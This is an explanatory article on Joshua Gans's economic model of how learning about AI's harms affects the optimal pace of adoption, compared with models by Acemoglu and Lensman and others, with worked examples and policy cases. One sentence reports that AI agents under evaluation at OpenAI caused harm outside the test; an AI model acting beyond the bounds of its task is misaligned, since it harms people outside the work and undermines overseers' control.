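# Joshua Gans on the optimal pace of AI adoption under learning about harms

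## Why might it be right to adopt AI slowly?

The optimal pace of AI adoption is a question in welfare economics about how quickly a society should adopt AI while its benefits are fairly clear and its harms are still uncertain. Joshua Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the answer depends on how people learn about the harms. If they can discover a harm only by using AI in the real world, the need to learn about it is usually a reason to adopt sooner. If testing or the passage of time can reveal the harm, that reason no longer applies.

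Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, was writing against a view that had gained support during 2023, that society should hold AI back until it understands the dangers. He released the paper in February 2024 as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 32105 and presented it at a panel meeting of the journal Economic Policy that April. The journal published the final version in 2025 (volume 40, issue 121, pages 199–219).

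In Gans's model, an imagined decision-maker called the social planner chooses the level of AI adoption that is best for society as a whole in each of two periods, x1 in the first and x2 in the second. Each unit of adoption yields a benefit b. With probability µ, AI is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d. Gans assumes that d is larger than b, so a planner who knew AI to be harmful would not want it. Before learning anything, an optimistic planner expects the benefit to exceed the damage (b > µd), and a pessimistic one expects the opposite (b < µd). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

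### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known call for delay is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Economists call this kind of rule ex ante regulation because it applies before a technology's release, whereas ex post regulation responds after harm has appeared.

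The Future of Life Institute wrote that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it added that the pause would not cover the use of systems already on the market. Any office or school could therefore have adopted GPT-4 during the six months. The pause would have delayed only the arrival of GPT-4's successors, and so their adoption. Gans's description of the letter as advocating "a pause on AI adoption" is therefore loose, but the letter does rely on the reasoning he objects to, which is to hold off, use the time to learn, and then go ahead with more confidence. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, states that the case for a pause is a case for learning during the pause.

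### Why waiting can pay

Suppose a school system must decide whether to give every pupil an AI tutor this year or next. The tutor brings a benefit of 10 a year, but there is a one in four chance that it harms learning, in which case it does damage of 30 a year. The expected gain is 10 minus 7.5, or 2.5 a year, so the planner is an optimist. Adoption is also irreversible, because once teachers have rebuilt their lessons around the tutor, the schools cannot scale it back, whatever they find out. Ignoring discounting, adopting now has an expected value of 5 over two years.

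Suppose instead that a study will show by the end of the first year whether the tutor is safe, regardless of what the schools do. Schools that wait give up the first year's gain, but in the second year they adopt only if the tutor is safe. Waiting gives them a three in four chance of a gain of 10, which is worth 7.5, so even an optimist should wait.

This is the precautionary motive, a reason to hold back now to avoid being locked into a harm discovered later. It doesn't require any special dislike of risk, since the planner maximises the expected total. Compared with a world where no learning is possible, the prospect of learning lowers the return to early adoption in this example, so Gans says that learning "delays" adoption. When the prospect of learning raises that return, he says that learning "accelerates" adoption.

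The case for waiting is easily overturned, though. If the schools can drop the tutor when bad news comes, adopting now is worth 2.5 in the first year and 7.5 in the second, for a total of 10, which is more than waiting is worth. If the study produces no results, waiting only loses a year of benefits, and is worth 2.5 against 5 for adopting now. And with these benefits and damages, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above one in five. Below that, the schools should adopt at once, even if they can never reverse the decision.

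The argument comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop wild land now or wait, knowing that development is permanent and that the value of the untouched land will become clearer with time. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values take irreversible steps too often, even if they are neutral towards risk.

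Arrow and Fisher called the missing term quasi-option value, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain it as a kind of tax. A school system that ignored the coming study would compare 5 for adopting with 2.5 for waiting, and adopt. A notional tax of 5 on adoption, the difference between the value of waiting with the study and without it, would lead it to wait, which is the right choice. An irreversible step can still be right if its benefit is large enough to outweigh the tax. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the planner learns by waiting.

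### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, an NBER working paper from July 2023. Gans was responding to this working paper, and *AER: Insights* published a revised version in September 2024.

They divide the economy into a continuum of sectors. Each starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one. Every sector can use the new technology, which improves at a rate gN a year, faster than the old technology's gO. With probability µ the new technology leads to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. They have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate λ, so with λ at 0.05 a year the average wait is 20 years. When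 it strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to that technology's quality. Each of those sectors then has a probability η of being unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to roll back chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

(The letters clash with those of Gans. His λ is the chance that a laboratory detects a harm that exists, not the rate at which a disaster arrives, and his δ is the discount factor, where Acemoglu and Lensman write δi for the damage in sector i.)

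As long as no disaster comes, the planner's belief that one is on its way falls according to

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

This is Bayes's rule in continuous time. Only a harmful technology can produce the disaster, and its chance of doing so over any short period is proportional to λ. Each year without a disaster is therefore slight evidence of safety, or in Acemoglu and Lensman's phrase, "no news is good news". The belief changes fastest when µ is near one half and hardly at all when the planner is already almost sure. If the probability that the technology is harmful starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, it falls by about 0.8 of a percentage point in the first year without a disaster. After twenty such years it is about 8%, and after forty about 3%.

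A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

αQN − QO > µλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δi − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

QN and QO are the qualities of the new and old technologies, α measures how well the new one suits the sector, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output now. On the right, µλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If both happen, the sector permanently loses the amount in the bracket, which is the output it would have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Over time µ falls and the gap between QN and QO widens, so the condition is met first in the sectors with the least potential for damage and last in those with the most.

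Optimal adoption is therefore gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. (The 2023 version omitted "typically".) Adoption speeds up even though learning slows as µ gets small, because expected damage is proportional to µ. Each time µ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage, so the remaining sectors adopt AI more and more quickly.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the old technology's growth at 2% a year, the discount rate at 4%, the initial probability of disaster at 20% and λ at 0.05. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot return to the old technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Applying the rule to the 2.6% case gives a convex adoption path, in which the first sector switches after about 18 years,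 half have switched by year 35, and the rest follow in the next eight years.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. And when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of it. The effect takes time to appear. In the example, the faster technology gets its first users sooner, after about nine years, but the dangerous sectors must wait longer. The effect also requires large damages. In sectors where the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth calls for more adoption.

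The sixty-year figure should not be taken too seriously, because it depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of losses at today's level if growth is 3.8%, but only about 71 years if growth is 2.6%. The 20% figure is also uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman got it by doubling the median answer, about 10%, from a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, but human extinction is different from a disaster that costs a sector five times its output. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which explains part of the long initial wait. The case for gradual adoption still holds, but these assumptions make the specific dates unreliable.

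Without intervention, firms adopt AI sooner than the planner would, because they apply the same rule but count only the part of the damage that falls on them. In one illustration, firms count only the square root of the social damage, so they treat a damage of 4 as 2. With the slower technology, the last sector then switches after about 30 years instead of 43. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. Pervasive disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, in which case a sector that ought to switch late may be among the first.

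### What the planner learns by standing still

All of these results rest on the belief equation, which does not depend on how many sectors have switched to AI. The planner learns as much from a year in which no harm comes to light when nobody uses AI as when every sector does. Slower adoption therefore gives up some output but does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and think it not unreasonable, since people can come to recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

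Gans uses the term "lab learning" for finding out about harm through testing or the passage of time, regardless of the level of adoption. He contrasts this with "learning by doing", in which people find out about harm only through real-world adoption, and more adoption makes discovery more likely. A pilot, or beta test, is a release to a limited group of users to learn about harm before wider release. How much people can learn from a pilot depends on which of these two descriptions is closer to how harm is actually discovered.

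Environmental economists had already considered this question. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call it "a very important assumption" that learning does not depend on how much land the planner develops first. They thought the assumption was right for wild land, because people discover the medicinal value of a rare plant by studying it, and clearing its habitat teaches them nothing. But in 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, and independently J. R. Miller and F. Lad, had pointed out that the conclusion changes if only development can produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann conceded that this strengthens the case for some development, and gave the example of oil off the coast of California, where people find out whether a field is worth exploiting by drilling exploratory wells. Gans thinks many of AI's harms are like the oil, because nobody can properly assess the harm from misinformation,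 the disruption of education or the replacement of workers until people are using the systems in earnest.

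## When does Gans's model favour faster adoption?

Gans models this idea by making the planner's chance of discovering harm depend on the level of AI adoption. Adoption in each period lies between 0 and 1, and can stand for the number of users, the range of uses, or both. Harmful AI causes damage whether or not the planner detects it. The planner receives a signal of that harm before the second period with probability x1, the level of adoption in the first. So the planner is certain to discover the harm under full adoption, has a 30% chance of doing so at 30% adoption, and learns nothing if nobody adopts AI. If AI is harmless, no signal ever comes. A signal therefore proves that AI is harmful, but without one the planner can't rule out harm that nobody has noticed yet.

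When no signal comes, the planner lowers the probability of harm from µ to

µ̃ = µ(1 − x1) / [µ(1 − x1) + 1 − µ]

The numerator is the probability that AI is harmful and nobody noticed. The denominator adds the probability that it is harmless. The more people use AI, the more a period without observed harm lowers the probability that it is harmful. If µ, the initial probability of harm, is 0.27, a first period without observed harm lowers it to about 0.16 when half of society uses AI and to zero when everyone does.

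Suppose the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A planner breaks even when the probability of harm µ equals b/d, which is 0.25. An optimist puts this probability at 20%, a slightly pessimistic planner at 27% and a very pessimistic one at 50%. If learning is impossible, the optimist adopts fully in both periods and expects a total payoff of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.38. The two pessimists never adopt.

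### Learning by doing with reversible adoption

Suppose that adoption is reversible. After a signal of harm the planner abandons AI, because d is larger than b, and the second period is worth nothing. After silence the planner adopts fully, provided that b is at least µ̃d. Silence has probability 1 − µx1, and multiplying this by the expected gain b − µ̃d gives b − µd + µx1(d − b). The expected total over both periods is then

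V = x1(b − µd) + δ[b − µd + µx1(d − b)]

The last term in the bracket is the value of learning. With probability µx1 the planner discovers a real harm and abandons AI, avoiding a net loss of d − b. Each extra unit of early adoption therefore adds b − µd directly and δµ(d − b) through learning.

For an optimist both amounts are positive, so x1 should be 1. Learning raises the expected total for the planner at 20% from 0.38 to 0.92, but this planner would adopt fully in the first period even without it.

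The choice is less simple for a pessimist, because the bracket counts only when it is positive. If very few people use AI, seeing no harm is not enough to change a pessimist's mind, so early adoption brings an expected loss and no offsetting gain from learning. For the planner at 27%, this is true until x1 reaches about 0.10. Beyond that point, the gain from learning exceeds the expected loss for every further unit of adoption. The expected total therefore falls and then rises as x1 increases, so the best choice is either no adoption or full adoption.

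Full adoption is worth b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b. The pessimist accepts an expected loss in the first period in return for the full benefit in the second if AI turns out to be harmless. This is better than never adopting when

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

In the example, the cutoff is about 39%. The planner at 27% expects to lose 0.08 in the first period and gain 0.66 from the second, so it should adopt fully even though AI looks harmful on balance. The planner at 50% expects to lose 1 and gain only 0.45, so it should not adopt.

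The draft that Gans presented to the April 2024 panel has a sign error here. The denominator appears as d − δb, although the expression it is derived from is correct. The printed formula would put the cutoff at 0.61, so the planner who puts the probability of harm at 50% would adopt at an expected loss of 0.55. With a damage of 2 instead of 4, the cutoff would be 1.73, which is impossible for a probability and would mean adopting AI even when harm is certain. The correct cutoff is below 1 whenever d exceeds b.

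Under the corrected formula, the cutoff is always less than 1 + δ times the break-even probability b/d. Because δ is below 1, the prospect of learning in this two-period model can never double the highest probability of harm at which a planner is willing to adopt.

### Learning by doing with irreversible adoption

Now suppose that x2 cannot be lower than x1. (Acemoglu and Lensman let a sector get stuck with some probability, while Gans takes the two extremes separately.) If a signal of harm comes, the planner can no longer rescue those who have already adopted, and can only keep everyone else out. The expected total becomes

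V = (x1 + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x1(1 − x1)

This again assumes full adoption in the second period if no harm has been discovered. The final term is the value of learning, where x1 is the chance of discovering a harm that exists and 1 − x1 is the share of society that can still act on the discovery. Their product is largest when x1 is one half. It is zero when everybody adopts at once, because the planner then learns the truth but can't act on it.

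The derivative of V with respect to x1 is b − µd + δµ(d − b)(1 − 2x1). Setting it to zero gives

x1 = 1/2 + (b − µd) / [2δµ(d − b)]

An optimist who adopts partially should therefore start with more than half of society, and a pessimist with less than half. The formula reaches 1, or full adoption, when µ is at most b/[(1 + δ)d − δb], which is about 0.149 in the example.

For the planner at 20%, the best x1 is about 0.69. This plan has an expected total of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for adopting fully at once and 0.18 for waiting a period. As a precaution, the planner keeps about a third of society from adopting in the first period, but a complete halt isn't justified because the planner would then learn nothing.

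For a planner who starts with a 27% probability of harm, the formula has about 45% of society adopting in the first period. If no harm comes to light, the probability of harm falls to 17% and the rest of society adopts in the second period. The expected total value is only 0.07, but this is still better than never adopting, which is worth zero.

That comparison with zero is essential for a pessimist. Write A for µd − b, the expected loss per unit, and K for δµ(d − b). At the best partial level the plan is worth

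(K − A)²/4K − δA

which is positive only if A/K is below r = 1 + 2δ − 2√(δ(1 + δ)). In terms of µ, the condition is

µ < b / [d − δr(d − b)]

The cutoff in the example is about 0.286. As µ rises towards the cutoff, the best x1 falls to 0.41. Above the cutoff, the best x1 is zero.

Gans's panel draft leaves out this comparison. It places the upper cutoff at (1 + 2δ)b/[(1 + δ)d + δb], or about 0.33, where the partial plan stops being consistent with full adoption after silence. But the plan stops being worthwhile before that point. A planner at 30% who followed the rule would set x1 to 0.38 and expect to lose about 0.07. The draft's formula for partial adoption also mistakenly has b(1 − δµ) in the numerator instead of δµ(d − b), so it gives 0.94 instead of 0.69 for the planner at 20%. Correcting these mistakes changes the amounts and cutoffs considerably, but not the directions in Gans's summary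 table.

Gans suggests that with more than two periods, a pessimist might start with a modest level of adoption and raise it as periods pass without harm. The pessimist would then be accepting an expected loss at first in order to gain information.

### Lab learning

Under lab learning, the chance of discovering an existing harm is fixed at λ. Fisher and Hanemann had called this "independent learning" in the environmental case. Gans also points to a similar distinction that Matthew Spitzer and Eric Talley drew for financial regulation in 2014, between analytical learning and field experimentation. The updated belief has the same form as before, with λ in place of x1:

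µ̃ = µ(1 − λ) / [µ(1 − λ) + 1 − µ]

If λ is 0.5, the laboratory finds half of all real harms. When it finds nothing, a 20% probability of harm falls to 11%, 27% falls to 16%, and 50% falls to 33%. The planner who started at 27% can then adopt in the second period. The planner who started at 50% still can't, because 33% is above the break-even point of 25%.

When adoption is reversible, nothing the planner does in the first period affects the second. Each unit of early adoption is therefore worth b − µd, the same as without learning, so an optimist adopts fully at once and a pessimist waits. The pessimist may adopt later after learning more, but the prospect of learning is no reason to adopt in the first period.

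With irreversible adoption, early adopters also risk getting stuck with a harm that the laboratory goes on to find. As long as a clean laboratory result would be enough to justify adoption in the second period, each unit adopted early is worth

b − µd − δµλ(d − b)

This doesn't depend on x1, so the planner again chooses all or nothing. Early adoption is right only if µ is at or below b/[d + δλ(d − b)], or about 0.187. At µ = 20%, the planner should therefore wait, for an expected total of 0.45 instead of 0.38. The AI tutor in the schools was a case of this kind, with no discounting and a study certain to find any harm, so its cutoff was 10/(30 + 20), or one in five.

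Deep pessimists, for whom even a clean result would not justify adoption, do not adopt in either period. In the example, these are planners who put the probability of harm above 40%.

The best first-period adoption for the three planners is as follows.

| | µ = 0.20 | µ = 0.27 | µ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 |
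| Lab learning, reversible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What "accelerate" means

Gans summarises his results in a table of the effect of learning on first-period adoption. Rearranged by type of planner, it reads as follows.

| | Optimistic planner | Pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing, reversible | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | Delay | Accelerate |
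| Lab learning, reversible | Same | Same |
| Lab learning, irreversible | Delay | Same |

"Accelerate" here means only that learning raises the marginal return to x1, the value of slightly more early adoption. A higher return need not lead to more adoption. With reversible adoption and learning by doing, planners below the break-even point of 0.25 would adopt fully even without learning, and planners above 0.39 do not adopt at all even with it. Learning changes the decision only for the moderate pessimists in between.

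Gans doesn't apply this definition consistently in the table, either. Under lab learning with irreversible adoption, a moderate pessimist's marginal return is lower than without learning, which is a delay by his definition. But the table entry is "same" because the planner chooses zero adoption with or without learning. In the text, Gans calls the effect a weak delay, which covers both readings.

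Gans writes in the abstract of the published version that the case for acceleration is stronger when AI adoption is potentially reversible. In the example, learning by doing leads a planner who would otherwise refuse AI to adopt it at probabilities of harm between 25% and about 39% if the decision can be reversed, but only between 25% and about 29% if it can't. In the irreversible case, it also leads more optimistic planners, who put the probability between 15% and 25%, to adopt less. Learning by doing then slows adoption over a wider range of beliefs than it speeds it up, even though real use is the only source of information.

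This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Economic Policy's summary that "there is no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal harm. The claim is right for reversible adoption, but an optimist who cannot reverse adoption has a reason to delay part of it. The summary is more careful elsewhere, where the argument depends on reversibility and exempts people who are "really worried". In the reversible example, these are people who put the probability of harm above 39%.

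Gans's model contains a planner but no firms, so its case for faster adoption is not a comparison with today's market. He presents the model as an account of what adoption policy should aim for, not of whether governments need to intervene. For the planner at 27% who cannot reverse adoption, learning raises the best x1 from 0 to 0.45, which counts as acceleration. But if firms were about to take AI to full adoption, this planner would have to hold them to less than half of that level. A government could therefore accept Gans's argument and still conclude that the market is moving too fast.

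### When both kinds of learning are available

Most technologies allow more than one kind of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) classify Gans's work as learning by doing and Acemoglu and Lensman's as learning by waiting, and build a model that contains both. In it, a technology can only be scaled up. Both scaling up and waiting produce information, but scaling up risks an irreversible mistake and waiting postpones the gains.

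Gans's reversible model is easy to extend in the same direction. Suppose that a laboratory and ordinary users look for harm independently of each other. Users then add to the planner's knowledge only when the laboratory has missed something, which happens with probability 1 − λ. If a clean laboratory result would be enough for the planner to adopt in the second period, each unit of early adoption is worth

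b − µd + δµ(d − b)(1 − λ)

A better laboratory weakens the case for adopting early to learn about harms. The planner at 27% should still adopt fully at once if the laboratory finds half of all harms, but should wait for its result if it finds more than about 89%. For a planner at 30%, who has more to lose in the first period, the threshold is about 75%.

Gans's case for faster adoption can hold even if laboratories learn something about AI's harms, as long as they miss enough. How much they must miss depends on how pessimistic the planner is. An optimistic planner who can reverse adoption never needs to wait for laboratory results.

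However, the two sources of information may not be independent. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for new evidence that changes how people interpret what they saw at lower levels of use, and for side effects that become visible only with time. If a harm takes years to appear even among many users, moving quickly to full adoption exposes more people to it without necessarily revealing it sooner.

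## Which assumptions does the result depend on?

Gans's case for adopting AI sooner holds only for harms that people can't find without using AI, that take a large number of users to find, and that society can still respond to once they are found. Some of AI's harms fit this description much better than others.

### Can laboratories find the harm?

A laboratory result applies to the outside world only if the process under study works the same way after release. Gans accepts that this condition often holds for medicines, building standards and physical products, and that the usual safety screening can work for AI in those fields. But he argues that when people adjust to AI and to one another, laboratory tests can identify only the direct effects, not the equilibrium effects, which are the effects once everyone has adjusted.

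Gans gives two examples of how a short trial could mislead regulators. Generative AI might at first make it harder for schools to assess pupils, who could then lose motivation, but over a longer period it might give them new and more personal ways to learn. Regulators who relied on the short trial would hold back something harmless. A new social media algorithm might look innocuous at first but change behaviour more broadly after release, so regulators would approve something harmful.

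Gans's formal model includes only the second kind of mistake. His laboratory can miss a real harm, but it never condemns a harmless system. Adding false alarms would help his case. Take a planner who puts the probability of harm at 30% and can reverse adoption, with the same benefit of 1, damage of 4 and discount factor of 0.9 as before. If the laboratory finds 90% of real harms and raises no false alarms, waiting for its result is worth 0.55, compared with 0.43 for adopting fully at once. If it also condemns one in five harmless systems, waiting is worth only 0.42. (These figures are not in Gans's paper, but they follow from his model.)

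Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning does not depend on adoption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for unemployment or the disruption of schools. They note that their results stay the same if each sector faces its own disaster and beliefs about each one follow the same equation. A school system would then learn about harm from AI tutors at the same speed whether or not any pupil had one. That is hard to believe when the harm comes from pupils and teachers changing their habits. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they vary the size of the damages and the differences between sectors, but learning never depends on adoption.

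They do say in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, or about how to use AI safely in a particular sector, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. On this point they are closer to Gans than their main model suggests. But they also say that early adoption may increase the risk of a disaster, in which case a planner who adopts AI to learn about the harm also makes it more likely. Gans's model leaves this out, because in it AI is either harmful or harmless from the start and adoption only reveals which.

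A case from 2026 supports Acemoglu and Lensman on cyberattacks. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said that the software industry needed time to prepare for the model's skill in security research, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic knew about much of the danger before the public had used the model.

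Anthropic learned more from real use. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. The main limit on software security was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Gans says laboratories miss this kind of adjustment, though only about 50 organisations were needed to discover it.

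Testing can also cause harm. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI had caused harm outside the test.

The chance that a laboratory finds a harm, Gans's λ, therefore varies with the type of harm. For dangerous skills that developers can test directly, it may be high enough to justify waiting. There is much less reason to expect that for effects on schools, jobs or politics, where Gans's objection to waiting is strongest.

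### How many users does learning require?

Even if only real use can reveal a harm, it may not take much of it. In Gans's model, a trial on 5% of people finds only one harm in twenty. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let a small pilot reveal much more. If a share x of the population takes part, the chance of obtaining information is

π(x) = (x/κ)^α if x is below κ, and 1 otherwise

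Here κ is the smallest share of the population that is certain to produce information, and α, which is below 1, determines how likely smaller pilots are to produce it. (µ here is the number of users, not Gans's probability of harm, and α is unrelated to Acemoglu and Lensman's α.) If κ is 5% and α is one half, a pilot on 1.25% of the population has a 50% chance of producing information. As α approaches zero, even the tiniest pilot is enough, and the model approaches lab learning. Gans assumes the other extreme, where κ is the whole population and α is 1.

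The difference matters a great deal for Gans's result, as a comparison found in neither paper shows. Suppose his reversible model included a pilot on 5% of users that was certain to reveal whether AI is harmful. For the planner at 30%, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.63 in the second, for a total of 0.43. The planner learns just as much from the pilot, so the second-period gain is the same. But the pilot exposes only one-twentieth as many people, which reduces the expected first-period loss to 0.01 and raises the total to 0.62.

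The same calculation for other planners gives these expected totals.

| | µ = 0.20 | µ = 0.30 | µ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, full adoption at once | 0.92 | 0.43 | −0.55 |
| Reversible, 5% pilot first | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Irreversible, best plan in Gans's model | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversible, 5% pilot first | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

An optimist who can reverse adoption should still adopt fully, because a pilot would give up most of the first period's benefits. The pilot is better in every other case in the table. It makes some early use worthwhile for the planner at 50%, who should refuse AI altogether in Gans's model. If small pilots are this informative, the need to learn justifies having more people try AI early, but not having society adopt it widely.

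Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible adoption differently. They give the second period no weight, so a pilot has no value and the regulator allows any release whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. This makes sense if releasing a system to anyone means releasing it to everyone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, which lets anyone run it. But if schools rebuild their lessons around an AI tutor, a pilot locks in only the schools that take part.

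They propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first compares the system's expected benefit with its expected harm to everyone. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the system to the whole population. If not, the regulator allows only a pilot and caps its size. The cap is higher when society expects to gain more from acting on the results, and lower when each extra user is likely to do more harm. After the pilot, the regulator repeats the comparison using the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

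The regulator can apply this rule without knowing what the developer believes about the risks. This matters because developers in the model are more optimistic than society and bear only part of the harm. Without regulation, they skip some pilots that society would want and enrol too many people in others.

Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as this kind of limited release, only partly fits that description. Anthropic's stated purpose was to give defenders time to prepare as well as to gather information. A pilot is also informative only if its users resemble the people who will use the system later. Glasswing's partners were trying to secure software, so their experience is little guide to what attackers would do with the same model.

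Pilots can also miss equilibrium effects, for the same reason that laboratories do. Giving an AI tutor to 5% of pupils, scattered across a country, won't change what universities require or which skills employers pay for. For harms of this kind, κ may be the whole population, which Guerreiro and colleagues allow. Running the pilot in whole towns or school districts would help detect local effects, but not national ones.

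There is little evidence on how well such schemes work in practice. Regulators often run them as "sandboxes", where firms can try products under special rules. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes since 2015. But Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that the available evidence shows benefits only for the firms that take part. It does not show whether sandboxes improve regulation or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans favours small-scale experiments.

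### Limits that change with the evidence

A fixed cap on a pilot soon becomes out of date. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who knows less than the developer and does not know what the developer might learn. They propose an adaptive sandbox, in which the developer can expand a technology up to a limit without additional tax but cannot go beyond it. The regulator raises the limit as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lowers it as it becomes less confident.

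Both parts of the rule come from the assumption that the developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator. If the developer wants to stop, a regulator with the same information would want to stop too, so the regulator doesn't need to interfere below the limit. If the developer wants to continue, the regulator can't conclude that continuing is wise, so the limit has to be firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the regulator a better guaranteed result across everything the developer might learn.

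Their advice also depends less on whether Gans is right or Acemoglu and Lensman are. In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo found that their main results were essentially unchanged when learning could come with the passage of time as well as from developing the technology. A regulator could therefore set up an adaptive limit without first deciding how much laboratories can discover.

Anthropic widened access to its models in a similar way. While it was still restricting Mythos Preview, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. In June 2026, less than three months after the restricted release, it released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biological uses (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Besides providing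 information, the delay gave Anthropic time to reduce the damage the AI model could do, a benefit of waiting that Gans's two-period model leaves out. Anthropic also set its own limits, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo give that job to a regulator.

### Very large harms

When damage is large, the prospect of learning justifies full adoption only if harm is very unlikely. With a benefit of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Gans's cutoff for full, reversible adoption falls as damage grows.

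| Damage d | Cutoff without learning | Cutoff with learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.19% |

Learning still nearly doubles the acceptable probability in the last row, but only from one in a thousand to about one in five hundred. People disagree about the risks by far more than this. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on AI's extreme risks in which estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. Two planners who accept Gans's model could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because they started with different estimates.

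A pilot would help here too, as long as the damage grows with the number of users. If d is 1,000, a pilot on 5% of users that is certain to reveal whether the system is harmful is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below about 1.9%, ten times the cutoff for full adoption. But some damage does not depend on the number of users. If one person in the pilot could use the system to start a pandemic, keeping everyone else out would give little protection.

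Gans's argument fails if the first period's damage is permanent, because switching AI off afterwards doesn't reduce the loss. Full adoption is then worth no more than it would be without learning, and the cutoff falls back to b/d.

Gans does not claim that his model covers such cases. He is concerned with harms with precedents in earlier waves of information technology, such as job losses from automation, misinformation and cybersecurity threats. For existential risk he refers readers to other work, including *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. As Acemoglu and Lensman explain, whether society should use AI in that model depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether the wellbeing they can get from consumption has an upper limit. Nobody in Jones's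 model learns about the risk over time, so the model does not settle how quickly to adopt AI either.

### Harms that are slow to appear

Gans assumes that if everyone uses a harmful AI system, the harm will certainly come to light before the second period. If only half of harms appear that soon, full adoption is worth 0.025 to the planner at 30%, down from 0.43. If fewer than about 47% appear in time, this planner should not adopt at all.

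The greater danger is that the planner does not know the harm is slow to appear. If only one harm in five appears in the first period, full adoption without visible harm in that period should lower the probability of harm from 30% to about 26%, which is still above the break-even point of 25%. But a planner who expected every harm to appear promptly would take the lack of visible harm as proof of safety and continue with full adoption.

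Guerreiro and colleagues partly allow for this problem, since the harm that people observe in the short run can differ from the long-run harm. But the difference averages zero in their model, so early results are right on average. If a harm builds up slowly, early results understate it on average, and running a larger pilot over the same period would not correct this.

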